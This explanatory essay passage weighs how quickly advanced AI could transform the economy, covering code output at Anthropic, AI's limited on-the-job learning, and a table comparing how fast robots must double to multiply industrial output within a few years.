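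Anthropic's software development shows that AI can increase output much more than it speeds up progress, even when adoption is nearly complete. Its staff merge about eight times as much code as they used to, but METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast. In the wider economy, new products also depend on marketing, regulation and customers' decisions, so a large increase in code should produce an even smaller increase in useful products. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between progress in methods and effects on the world, although reluctance to use AI does not explain the gap at Anthropic.

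Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that another reason AI has not spread further into ordinary work is that it cannot learn on the job as people do. If it could, AI companies would not need to pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Most jobs depend on many small skills specific to one workplace, and nobody can build a practice environment for each. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thought it "totally wrong" that current systems could automate all white-collar work, but expected superintelligence by 2030.

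The two opinions are compatible if AI research solves the learning problem. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is fully automated, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. If weak learning is the main reason for slow adoption, adoption could speed up suddenly once AI learns well, because employers could give it a job and let it pick up the details. If the main reasons are safety trials, laws and construction, better AI would help much less. Revenue figures can't yet show which explanation is right, because no AI on sale learns as well as people do.

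### What could fit into a few years

Work that people do entirely on computers could change very quickly. AI that could replace a programmer, a mathematician or an analyst would need chips but no new factories of its own, and companies could copy it as soon as it worked. In 80,000 Hours' fast scenario, ten million AI researchers become 300 million smarter ones in less than a year, while daily life outside the data centre changes little. This could happen within a few years if the software feedback is strong enough.

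Physical change on the same scale is much harder to fit into five years. Suppose superintelligence arrives in two years, leaving three for output to rise two-hundredfold. If robots started out doing 1% as much work as people, they would have to double every two and a half months. Even if converted car factories had already built enough robots to match the whole human workforce, the robots would still have to double slightly faster than every five months. xAI took four months to build its Colossus data centre, which was unusually quick, and that was a single site using chips and equipment other companies had already made. The industrial economy, including its chip factories and power plants, would have to keep doubling at roughly that pace.

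| Route | What limits it | Time for output to rise two-hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants that make every worker 25% more productive | the number of people | never |
| Robots costing under $10,000, with 30% growth | how much output owners reinvest | 20 years |
| GATE's default settings | investment in computer hardware | about 20 years after AI can do 10% of tasks |
| Robots that start at 1% of human work and double every year | chip factories and power plants | 14 years |
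| Robots that start level with people and double every five months | how fast industry can copy all of its equipment | just over 3 years |

Only the last row fits into a few years, and it leaves out the time needed to develop the robots and build the first billion or so. Current trends do not lead to doubling times that short, so a forecaster who expects them must assume that superintelligence would find much faster ways to build things. *AI 2027* makes this assumption and places its robot economy in special zones where ordinary rules do not slow construction. The chip and robot loops could produce a comparable change without superintelligence, but it would take one or two decades once the machines are good enough.

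80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that AI progress will slow after 2028, as computing power becomes harder to expand, and that strong software feedback will begin only in the 2030s. By then there might be many more robots, power plants and chip factories for superintelligent AI to work with, so an intelligence explosion could change the physical world faster than one in 2027, which would begin with very few capable robots.
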